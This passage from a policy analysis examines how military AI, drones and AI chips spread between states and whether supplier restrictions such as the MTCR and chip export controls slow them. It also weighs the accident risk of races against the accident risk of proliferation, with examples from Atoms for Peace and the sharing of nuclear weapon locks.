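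Their theory applies to some aspects of AI better than others. A trained model, unlike a jet engine, is easy to copy once someone has the file. Tacit knowledge still matters for training a better model, integrating a model into a weapon and using the weapon well. But integration can be much easier than it is for a fighter jet. Installing one Ukrainian targeting kit on a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, according to CSIS.

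Gilli and Gilli were too dismissive of drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", since drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to make reliable and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Russia and Ukraine now each make millions of uncrewed systems a year. Gilli was right about countermeasures, since jamming is why guidance modules are so valuable, but cheap drones turned out not to need much reliability.

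### Armed groups

Armed groups have adopted drones quickly without AI. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels that rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023.

They conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has moved between conflicts so far. People who have fought know how to avoid countermeasures and fit drones into existing tactics, and a group can't download this tacit knowledge. In 2025 there were reports that men linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The rise in attacks came before those reports, so training in Ukraine is unlikely to explain most of it.

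Guidance modules could make this skill less important. Some makers try to prevent unauthorized use of their modules. The VGI-9 requires a PIN code before each mission, so anyone who captures one can't use its targeting function without the code. But a group might still build its own module from open-source software, which such locks don't restrict.

### Which capabilities spread fast

These cases suggest very different speeds for different kinds of military AI. The times in the table are rough judgements, not measurements.

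| Capability | What a newcomer can buy or copy | What slows it down | Likely time to useful capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that translates, transcribes and sorts intelligence | Commercial and open-weight models | Poor data, secure networks | Months |
| Guidance modules for small drones | Modules, drones and open-source software | Pilots, supply of parts | Months for a few units, years for a whole army |
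| Targeting software for a large air campaign | The software | Sensors, aircraft, munitions, trained staff | Years |
| Drones that carry out whole missions alone | Parts of the software | Onboard computing, data, testing | Unknown, since nobody has fielded them |
| Stealth fighters and their engines | Blueprints, or finished aircraft from a willing seller | Industrial base, tacit knowledge | Decades to build |

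The capabilities in the first two rows could change a local war between small states, or a government's fight with rebels, before outsiders have agreed on any response. Advantages that depend on satellites, large air forces and experienced engineers will stay with the United States, and perhaps China, for much longer. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but an army may not need the best model to sort intercepted calls or guide a drone for its last kilometre.

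Full autonomy for small drones is the hardest case to classify. Nobody can achieve it today, but the main obstacles are the models and the computers that run them, and both are improving. Ukrainian firms already design their software so that they can replace one function without redesigning the drone. If someone achieves full autonomy on cheap hardware, an army that already owns thousands of drones with suitable computers could acquire it through a software update.

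## Can supplier restrictions slow the spread?

Exporting governments have tried since 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and large drones, and since 2022 that of advanced AI chips. Their record suggests that refusing to sell can work for years when few countries make the item. It slowed the spread of ballistic missiles, and it is keeping China short of computing power. It did much less to stop armed drones, and it can delay an army's access to AI models that anyone may download by only a few months.

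### The 1987 bargain on missiles

The main agreement on missiles and drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Seven industrial powers, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, announced it in April 1987 after secret negotiations, and it now has 35 members. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes the regime's guidelines as politically but not legally binding. Each government decides for itself whether to license an export.

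CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief that argues for much looser rules, describes the Missile Technology Control Regime's "no undercut" policy. If one member refuses to export a listed item, the others agree to refuse it too, so that no member gives up a sale only for another to make it. The policy matters because a buyer needs only one willing seller. If five suppliers each have an 80 per cent chance of turning a buyer away, and decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only 33 per cent.

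In June 1983, an American working group proposed the threshold for which missiles the members would restrict: a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. The payload came from a specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group took the range from a map of Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to spread. The threshold therefore reflects the weight of a crude nuclear bomb and does not depend on whether a weapon can find its own targets.

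Missiles and drones above the threshold are in Category I. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" their export, with rare exceptions, and may not export factories for making them at all. Category II includes many components and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. The US government judges Category II exports case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Most drones with a shorter range fall outside the regime, including the small ones used for much of the fighting in Ukraine.

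CSIS credits the regime with making missile programmes slower and more expensive, and with helping to roll them back in Brazil, Iraq and South Africa, though war and UN inspectors also did much to end Iraq's programme. Missile technology was easier to restrict because the United States and its allies had a large technological lead, and the Soviet Scud was the only ballistic missile above the threshold that had spread widely. Missile programmes are also hard to hide, because countries have to test what they build.

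American pressure even changed the behaviour of China, a supplier outside the regime. The United States imposed sanctions on China over missile transfers to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria. China no longer sells complete missile systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, although its 2004 application to join the regime failed because of concerns about what Chinese organisations were still supplying.

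A supplier with enough leverage can hold back even a rich ally for a long time. In 1979, South Korea agreed with Washington to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km. The two governments raised the limit to 300 km in 1997 and 800 km in 2012, and removed it in 2021. Restrictions delayed countries with other sources of help for less time. Iran and North Korea, which the missile control regime was meant to keep from getting missiles, now supply them to Russia.

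### How armed drones spread anyway

The regime treats a large drone much like a cruise missile, so the strong presumption of denial applied to America's best drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all members, as recipients of American Category I drones. Other countries turned to other suppliers. The United Arab Emirates acquired armed Chinese drones in 2015. The US State Department approved the sale of armed Reapers to the UAE in 2020, but the Biden administration paused the sale. By September 2022, the UAE had reportedly received 20 Turkish drones.

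CNAS counted 69 armed drone sales by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of these sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. The full dataset has 633 transfers, most of which were of unarmed drones or loitering munitions, or took place in earlier years.

Turkey has kept its lead. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54 countries with armed medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, the reusable kind that can circle for many hours. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey, and eight that already had armed drones have bought Turkish ones. The list leaves out one-way attack drones, which Iran has exported in large numbers, so it understates the overall spread of armed drones.

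The change has been especially quick in Africa. CNAS recorded about two transfers a year to the continent from 1995 to 2019, and nearly 13 a year from 2020. Military Africa magazine counts individual drones rather than transfers. Its data, reported in Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026), show that African countries have acquired 1,959 drones since 1980, more than half of them since 2020. The United States supplied 247, only 29 of them since 2020.

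### Did Turkey bypass the regime?

Turkey has been a member of the MTCR since 1997. A statement from the regime's meeting that November calls it the most recent member, and the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Arms Control and Disarmament* gives the same year. Reports on this trade can still leave the impression that Turkey is outside the regime. For example, Stone and Catchpole write in the Reuters report *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that Israeli, Chinese and Turkish companies often sell "under lighter or no restrictions".

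Turkey's best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, is too small for Category I. Its maker, Baykar, lists a payload of 150 kg in *Bayraktar TB2*, less than a third of the 500 kg threshold. Janes, a defence publisher, says this includes 85 kg for weapons and other stores carried outside the aircraft, which may be why published figures differ. Carrying less fuel would not raise the payload to 500 kg, because the whole aircraft weighs at most 700 kg at take-off.

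The TB2's range is long enough to bring it under the regime. Using Baykar's lower figures for speed and endurance, 90 knots and 18 hours, it would fly about 3,000 km. It belongs in Category II, so Turkey is free to approve each sale on its merits. Turkish drones mostly spread without breaking the regime's rules, because the strictest rule never applied to them.

Baykar's larger drone, the Akinci, far exceeds both thresholds, with a payload of 1,500 kg and a range of 6,000 km, according to Baykar. Yet Drone Wars' entries, which rely partly on press reports and satellite images, record Akincis delivered to at least eight countries, including Azerbaijan, Mali, Morocco, Pakistan and Somalia. Exports to that many countries are hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial that allows exceptions only on "rare occasions". Baykar has also agreed to produce Akincis jointly in Saudi Arabia. The guidelines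 prohibit exporting production facilities for such drones, but whether this deal breaks that rule depends on what equipment Turkey sends.

The regime has no penalty for members that interpret its guidelines loosely, and Turkey has strong reasons to do so. According to War on the Rocks, Baykar's exports rose from $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Turkish export policy puts strategic influence ahead of regulation. Coşkun (2022), in *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports*, does not expect Turkey to limit its exports in ways that would disadvantage it against other suppliers. He recommends that Turkey publish its sales and adopt a code of conduct, which might make buyers more careful but would not reduce their number.

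### Whether American restraint created its competitors

CNAS argues that the United States brought about the Chinese and Turkish competition by following the regime too strictly. CSIS agrees that denying exports has helped build drone industries, and cites Turkey, South Korea and Israel. Coşkun provides some evidence for this, describing a widespread Turkish view that the country had to develop its drones despite its allies' refusal to share technology. Refusing to sell drones to a country that can build its own may eventually create another supplier.

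But American drones would not have replaced all the Turkish ones. Many of Turkey's customers are poor states with civil wars, such as Burkina Faso and Mali, and Washington might have refused to sell them armed drones on human rights grounds anyway. The Turkish company also had to make drones that these countries could afford and operate.

Supplier restrictions may also have delayed the spread of armed drones more than is apparent from the current numbers. The United States carried out its first armed drone strike in November 2001, and armed Chinese drones began to reach countries such as Iraq and Saudi Arabia around 2015. For more than a decade, very few countries had armed drones. Nobody knows how much of that delay the restrictions caused, since China and Turkey would have needed time to develop their own drones anyway.

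The early substitutes were also worse. Jordan was reportedly so unhappy with the six Chinese CH-4s it acquired in 2016 that it put them up for sale. Iraq received between four and eight CH-4s in 2015, and a US military report suggested that only one still worked by 2019. A count of countries that own armed drones doesn't show this difference in quality. That gap has since narrowed, and the TB2 has a long combat record.

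### The American reinterpretations

The United States proposed looser rules for some drones in 2017 and 2018, but the regime makes decisions by consensus, and the other members did not all agree. In July 2020 the Trump administration instead changed how the United States applied the existing rules. It began to treat certain Category I drones that can't fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the strong presumption of denial on exporting them.

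Supporters of the change argued that the rules had become outdated. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, which defends the change, says many drones meet the technical definition of Category I but pose no threat of delivering nuclear weapons. Close allies had asked the United States not to act alone, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.

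The change had little effect on sales, and CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. This weakens the claim that the regime was the main obstacle. The US government had other reasons to refuse or delay sales, as the UAE's experience shows, and some buyers may have preferred a cheaper drone with fewer conditions.

On 15 September 2025, the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, case by case under its ordinary arms sales policy. In *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, Kuramitsu (2025) reports that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, and that an American official hoped to win the market back from Turkey and China. More than a year later, Drone Wars' entry for Saudi Arabia still listed Chinese and Turkish drones but no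 American ones.

The country that did most to create the regime has therefore stopped applying its strictest rule to drones. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones might be used to justify looser rules for missiles with conventional warheads. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the regime's members, which include both countries, have found it even harder to agree on anything, so they are unlikely to adopt new rules for autonomous drones.

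### Sensors and small chips

A supplier can also refuse to sell a part. Turkey's TB2 drone used a Canadian camera and targeting sensor, the Wescam MX-15D, until Canada banned that use because of Turkey's role in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Turkish drone exports*, the ban did little to deter Turkey.

The Canadian ban delayed Turkey by a few months and made the drone slightly worse. The encyclopedia article *Baykar Bayraktar TB2* reports that foreign restrictions caused no major problem and that Turkish parts had replaced all the affected ones by January 2021. However, the first Turkish sensor weighed 61 kg, compared with 45 kg for the Canadian one. The extra 16 kg, about a tenth of the drone's payload, caused difficulties with foreign buyers. A later Turkish sensor weighs about 52 kg, which cuts the extra weight by more than half. Turkey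 now has its own sensor industry and does not need Canadian supplies.

Computer chips for small drones are even harder to withhold. Western chips keep turning up in Russian drones despite sanctions. The Lancet, for example, contains smuggled Nvidia modules. Few companies design such chips, but they sell huge numbers of them for civilian products, and resellers can pass them from one country to another. Enough chips for thousands of drones also fit in a small shipment.

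The controls probably make these chips more expensive, but the increase matters little to the cost of an attack. Suppose a drone costs $500 and its computer another $100. If smuggling triples the price of the computer, the total rises from $600 to $800. An army would still use the weapon at that price, particularly against a tank. Supplier restrictions may do more to limit larger missiles that need rarer parts.

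### Chips in Chinese data centres

Training and running large AI models takes many thousands of expensive chips at once, so smuggling has to happen on a much larger scale. Analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines these as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, and warns that the measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

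By the end of 2025, allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, a research group. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. The true amount could be lower, since most of the allegations haven't been proved in court, or higher, since other smuggling may have gone unnoticed. An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), which used a statistical model to extrapolate from known cases, was around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

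Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Criminal cases show how smugglers get past the checks. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says the alleged $2.5 billion scheme sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If the allegations are true, inspectors need to do more than count machines, and the case for chips with built-in location verification is stronger.

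Defenders of chip controls reply that even this much smuggling leaves China far behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the largest American technology companies. China also can't easily make its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

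Under the delay formula given earlier, the extra quarter of computing power from the leak shortens the delay by log 1.25 / log g, however large the leader's advantage is. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, the delay shrinks by about four months. If it falls to a third every year, the delay shrinks by between two and three months. A control that would otherwise impose a two-year delay is still worth having if it imposes about 20 months.

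This reply is convincing for the total amount of AI China can train and run, but less so for any one military system. At the speed assumed earlier, 300,000 H100s working together could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. That is plenty of computation for most military uses if the government gives the army priority.

China's progress is also evidence that the quality of a model depends on more than computing power. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. By the formula, even if methods improve tenfold every year, a three-month lag implies that the leader has only 1.8 times as much computing power. The real gap between the two countries' companies is much larger, so Chinese developers must be making up for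 it in other ways, possibly including more efficient methods and training on the answers of American models. Chip controls may limit how many copies of a good model China can run more than they limit the model's quality.

### Models that anyone can download

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, so any other country waits the same three months for something close to the best public models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the wait would double to about six months, which is still short. If only American companies stopped, it would not change.

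The gap is wider for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month, so the gap may have narrowed since. Both estimates compare publicly available models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the best models overall.

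Military researchers already use open models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, but the company could not take the model back or make the researchers comply.

A developer has some control before it publishes a model. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

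That is a real but modest act of restraint by a supplier, a Chinese company that American export controls could not have compelled to act. Removing hacking material does not stop the model from summarising intelligence or planning supply convoys, which make up much more of what armies want than hacking does. Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips can also train the model on the missing material. This takes money and expertise, so the measure may hold back an amateur for much longer than a government.

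### When a leaky control buys time

Three conditions explain most of these differences. Denial works better when an item has few suppliers, when buyers have no close substitute, and when authorities can track the item after it leaves the factory. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, because nobody can observe how a technology would have spread without the controls.

| Item | Few suppliers | No close substitute | Can authorities track it? | What denial achieved |
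|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles after 1987 | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, because tests are visible | Years of delay, or decades in some countries |
| Large armed drones | Until about 2015 | Until about 2015 | Yes, often by satellite | Perhaps some delay at first, little now |
| The TB2's Canadian sensor | Yes | No | Partly | A few months and a heavier sensor |
| Small chips for drones | Few makers, many resellers | No | No | Probably higher prices |
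| Data-centre chips | Yes | Yes, so far | Partly | A large shortage of computing power in China |
| Open-weight models | No | No | No | Nothing after release |

Being able to track an item isn't enough to stop its spread, as armed drones show. Analysts can spot an Akinci drone on a runway in satellite images, but this doesn't stop a sale that the exporting government approves. Tracking helps mainly when suppliers agree to refuse a buyer and need to catch any supplier that cheats. Data-centre chips have the opposite problem, because their suppliers mostly comply with restrictions but lose track of the chips.

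Advocates of denial are right that a control can work even if some goods get through. If a quarter do, buyers who need an item in bulk, such as data-centre chips, still face a large shortage. Leaks matter much more when one copy is enough, as with a model's weights, or when a few items change a local war. A government fighting rebels, for example, may need only a handful of drones.

Supplier restrictions also weaken their own effect by giving capable buyers a reason to develop substitutes. The longer a restriction lasts, the more these buyers gain from a substitute, which may then reach countries that the original supplier would have refused. Turkey built drones and sensors that its allies would not share, and it now sells the drones to dozens of countries. Huawei plans to greatly improve the performance of its AI chips by 2030, although controls on manufacturing equipment and memory may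 prevent this.

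## When a remedy for one problem worsens the other

Chip controls may slow the spread of military AI but also give China a reason to compete harder. Other remedies carry similar risks, because a race and the spread of a technology do harm in different ways. Racing makes an accident more likely in each state that has military AI, since armies under pressure test less and automate more decisions, while spread increases the number of states that could have an accident.

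### Accident risk as arithmetic

Suppose each of n states has a chance p of a serious accident with military AI in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10 states and p at 2 per cent for each, the overall risk is 18.3 per cent. If a race doubles p to 4 per cent, the overall risk rises to 33.5 per cent. If the number of states doubles instead and p stays at 2 per cent, it rises almost as much, to 33.2 per cent.

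Suppose the ten states share safety methods that halve p, but the methods also make AI easier to adopt, so the number of states using it doubles. The risk is then 18.2 per cent, almost the same as before. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for real armies.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that sharing caused the number of adopters to double. If the ten newcomers would have adopted military AI anyway, then without sharing there would be 20 states, each with a 2 per cent risk, and sharing cuts the overall risk from 33.2 to 18.2 per cent. Much of the disagreement between people who would help new adopters and people who would deny them the technology is about which comparison is right.

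The newcomers may also be less careful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests that a state with little computing power and serious security problems may spend less on safety. If each of the original ten states carries a 1 per cent risk and each of ten newcomers carries a 3 per cent risk, the combined risk is 33.3 per cent.

The formula also treats accidents as independent. If all ten original states bought the same software and its flaws always caused accidents in all of them at once, the chance of any accident in a given year would be only 2 per cent, but all ten states would have one in the same year. The average would still be one accident every five years.

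Accidents might instead happen when two armies' systems react to each other, so the risk would depend on the number of pairs of states. Ten states form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If each pair has a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident, the risk of at least one accident among ten states is 16.5 per cent. Halving that chance while doubling the number of states raises the risk to 31.6 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because most pairs of states never confront each other. Spread among hostile neighbours is worse than spread among distant states because more of the pairs are likely to confront each other.

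The last assumption is that all accidents are equally bad. Suppose an accident in one of the original ten states, which include the nuclear powers, does ten times as much harm as one in a newcomer. Expected harm is then 2 units a year before sharing (10 × 0.02 × 10) and 1.1 afterwards (1 from the original states and 0.1 from the newcomers). Sharing nearly halves expected harm, although the chance of an accident hardly changes. Someone who worries mainly about accidents in the leading powers could reasonably accept sharing, but a small country next to one of the newcomers might not.

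Safety methods may also do less good in a race than outside one. Hatz describes a model in which investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. If a method halves the risk of each operation and an army responds by running twice as many operations, its yearly risk is unchanged.

### Chip controls and Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of American chip controls claim that the controls have pushed China to make its own chips, and that this makes the rivalry worse. These two claims need separate evidence.

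China is buying fewer American chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports estimates by the investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025 and was on track for 8 per cent in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese products to take nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2026, up from 45 per cent. The previous December, it had forecast about 50 per cent.

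Other estimates show a slower change. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Nvidia's share at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips shipped against Huawei's 572,000. Yet Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that its share was zero. These figures can't all measure the same thing, but they show change in the same direction.

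The Chinese company DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model. If more developers optimise their models for Huawei's chips, Chinese companies will have less reason to return to American ones.

Relaxing the controls has not brought Chinese customers back. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) recounts that when Washington began to consider H200 sales case by case in January 2026, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip. In April the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Part of the fall in Nvidia's share is therefore Beijing's choice, perhaps because it has seen sales cut off once and prefers a worse product that it controls.

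China also wanted its own chip industry before the controls of October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and the $47.5 billion fund it launched in May 2024 was the third. The controls probably accelerated an existing policy. Some of the loudest claims that the controls have backfired come from interested parties. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), which says the controls accelerated Chinese self-reliance, is an editorial in Global Times, a state newspaper.

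There is also good evidence that the controls still limit China's supply of AI chips. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, makes the Huawei 950PR chip without the most advanced lithography machines, and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Huawei's target of about 750,000 of these chips in 2026 is expected to fall short of demand. Analysts quoted in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) said Huawei would keep relying on stockpiles of foreign memory. Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes an industry analyst who says Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

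TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end AI chips to grow by about 83 per cent in 2026 while their share of the Chinese market doubles. If both forecasts are right, the total number of high-end AI chips sold in China will fall by about 8 per cent (1.83 ÷ 2 = 0.915). China could therefore become nearly self-sufficient and still get fewer new chips than the year before. This calculation leaves out smuggled chips and differences in power between models.

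The shortage may last. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter controls, along with limits on using American models' answers to copy them, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. A Chinese industry analyst in the article agrees that the gap could persist for some time and names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

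### Does self-sufficiency make the rivalry worse?

In Richardson's model, a control could weaken a rival and provoke it at the same time. A chip shortage would act like greater fatigue, because each addition to the arsenal would be a heavier burden. In the calm case described earlier, both countries settle at 10. If a control raises the second country's fatigue from 0.2 to 0.25 and changes nothing else, the first country settles at 8.75 and the second at 7.5. If the control also raises the second country's grievance from 1 to 1.5, both settle at 10 again. If that grievance instead rises to 2, the control makes the race worse, because the countries settle at 11.25 and 12.5.

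Nobody can measure grievance precisely, and the evidence about China's military response is thin. China's announced defence budget did not surge after the controls began, although secret spending could have changed. The latest controls did not stop the US and Chinese governments from talking. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The loss of leverage is a more convincing concern. While China needs American chips, the United States can offer them in exchange for restraint or threaten to withhold them. If China learns to do without them, the United States loses both options. A control that Washington might lift in return for a verified agreement would preserve more leverage than one China expects to be permanent, but American policy has changed so often that a promise to lift it is hard to believe.

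A self-sufficient China could also supply countries that the United States refuses, as Turkey did with drones. *Diffuse and Democratize*, a student essay (Masoud, 2026), argues that countries without access to American technology will buy it elsewhere. It cites RAND figures showing that Chinese models' share of global use rose from about 3 per cent to 13 per cent after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with the largest gains in developing countries and in countries closer to China. However, China has few chips to export for now because it is short of them at home.

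The claim that the controls have made the military rivalry harder is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown it.

### Atoms for Peace

Technical help can make a dangerous technology safer, but it can also teach the recipient how to use it. The best-studied example is Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal that the United States share civilian nuclear technology with recipients who promised to use it peacefully. The Soviet Union, France and others also exported nuclear technology.

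Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

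Suppliers usually had other aims. According to a Rising Powers Initiative summary of Fuhrmann's later book, governments used nuclear assistance to strengthen alliances, limit their enemies' influence and secure oil. The cases include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986. A supplier competing for allies has a reason to overlook the risk that one of them will want nuclear weapons.

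The finding is contested. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) includes replies from four scholars. One difficulty with any such study is that a government already interested in a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason, so the help may be partly a result of that interest.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. It finds that countries operating or building nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Regular purchases from foreign firms give intelligence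 agencies opportunities to gather information, reactors are easy to watch, and inspectors usually have access. Sanctions also do more damage to a country that could lose its energy programme.

Both results can be right, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements and Miller counted power programmes. Many countries received training or a research reactor without building a power station. They gained knowledge that nobody could take back, but not the large, visible and vulnerable industry that Miller thinks restrains governments. Miller also attributes the restraints to officials who feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb and worked to prevent that.

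For military AI, this suggests that help is safer when the supplier can see how the recipient uses it and can withdraw it. The supplier can do both to some extent when it provides access to a hosted model, but can do neither with trained engineers or downloaded weights. These are also the most useful kinds of help for an army that wants to be independent.

### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

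Cold War rivals also shared one kind of safety technology with much less risk. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because both sides could see the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets.

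The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so sharing the lock designs did not create a new nuclear power, and a lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive. In the accident formula, sharing locks lowers p without changing n, whereas Atoms for Peace risked increasing n. More complex technology is harder to share. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, finds that such cooperation requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information.

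Much of AI safety is harder to separate from performance than a bomb's lock is from the bomb. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats safety and performance as separate streams of research, so that rivals could share safety research and withhold performance research. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful. An army that learned to make its planning software follow orders more reliably would also gain a military capability.

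Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation and find two less risky. One is codifying good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly records what everyone already knows. The other is research on verification, such as ways to prove how much computing power a training run used. They suggest developing these tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, because the main danger is that a partner might secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier, because software built for safety research may speed up other research too, and tests for dangerous abilities can reveal national security secrets.

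Capacity-building programmes for new adopters could make the same distinction. Advice on reporting accidents or questioning a supplier adds little to an army's power. Realistic test ranges, battlefield data and engineers who can fix a failing system add much more, but an army also needs them to make its systems safe. The case for providing them is much stronger where the army already has the weapon, as the Soviet Union did.

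### Arming allies

A government that fears a rival's military AI may equip its allies as well as its own forces. This response to rivalry spreads the technology, because each ally that gains the capability is a new holder. If two rivals each equip five allies, the number of holders rises from 2 to 12. If each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance of an accident each year, the yearly chance of at least one accident rises from 4 to 21.5 per cent.

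Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that major powers have an incentive to supply friendly states and overlook their violations. Washington eased controls for the United Arab Emirates, a military partner, which fits this pattern. The pressure can also come from the weaker partner. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) predicted that if Russia fell further behind in AI, it would look to China for advanced technology, and China would have to choose between helping Russia and improving relations with the West.

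Great powers will probably show less restraint in sharing military AI with allies than they have with nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research by Matthew Kroenig that found great powers more likely than other states to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, even among allies. An ally with a nuclear bomb needs its protector less and could drag it into a nuclear war, while giving an ally better targeting software usually just makes the alliance stronger.

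With nuclear weapons, a great power could promise to defend an ally instead of arming it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains why allies may doubt such promises. The United States is far from the enemies it deters, so it could avoid nuclear retaliation by abandoning its allies. Europeans grew more afraid of this after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Allies that trust American protection less have more reason to want their own weapons.

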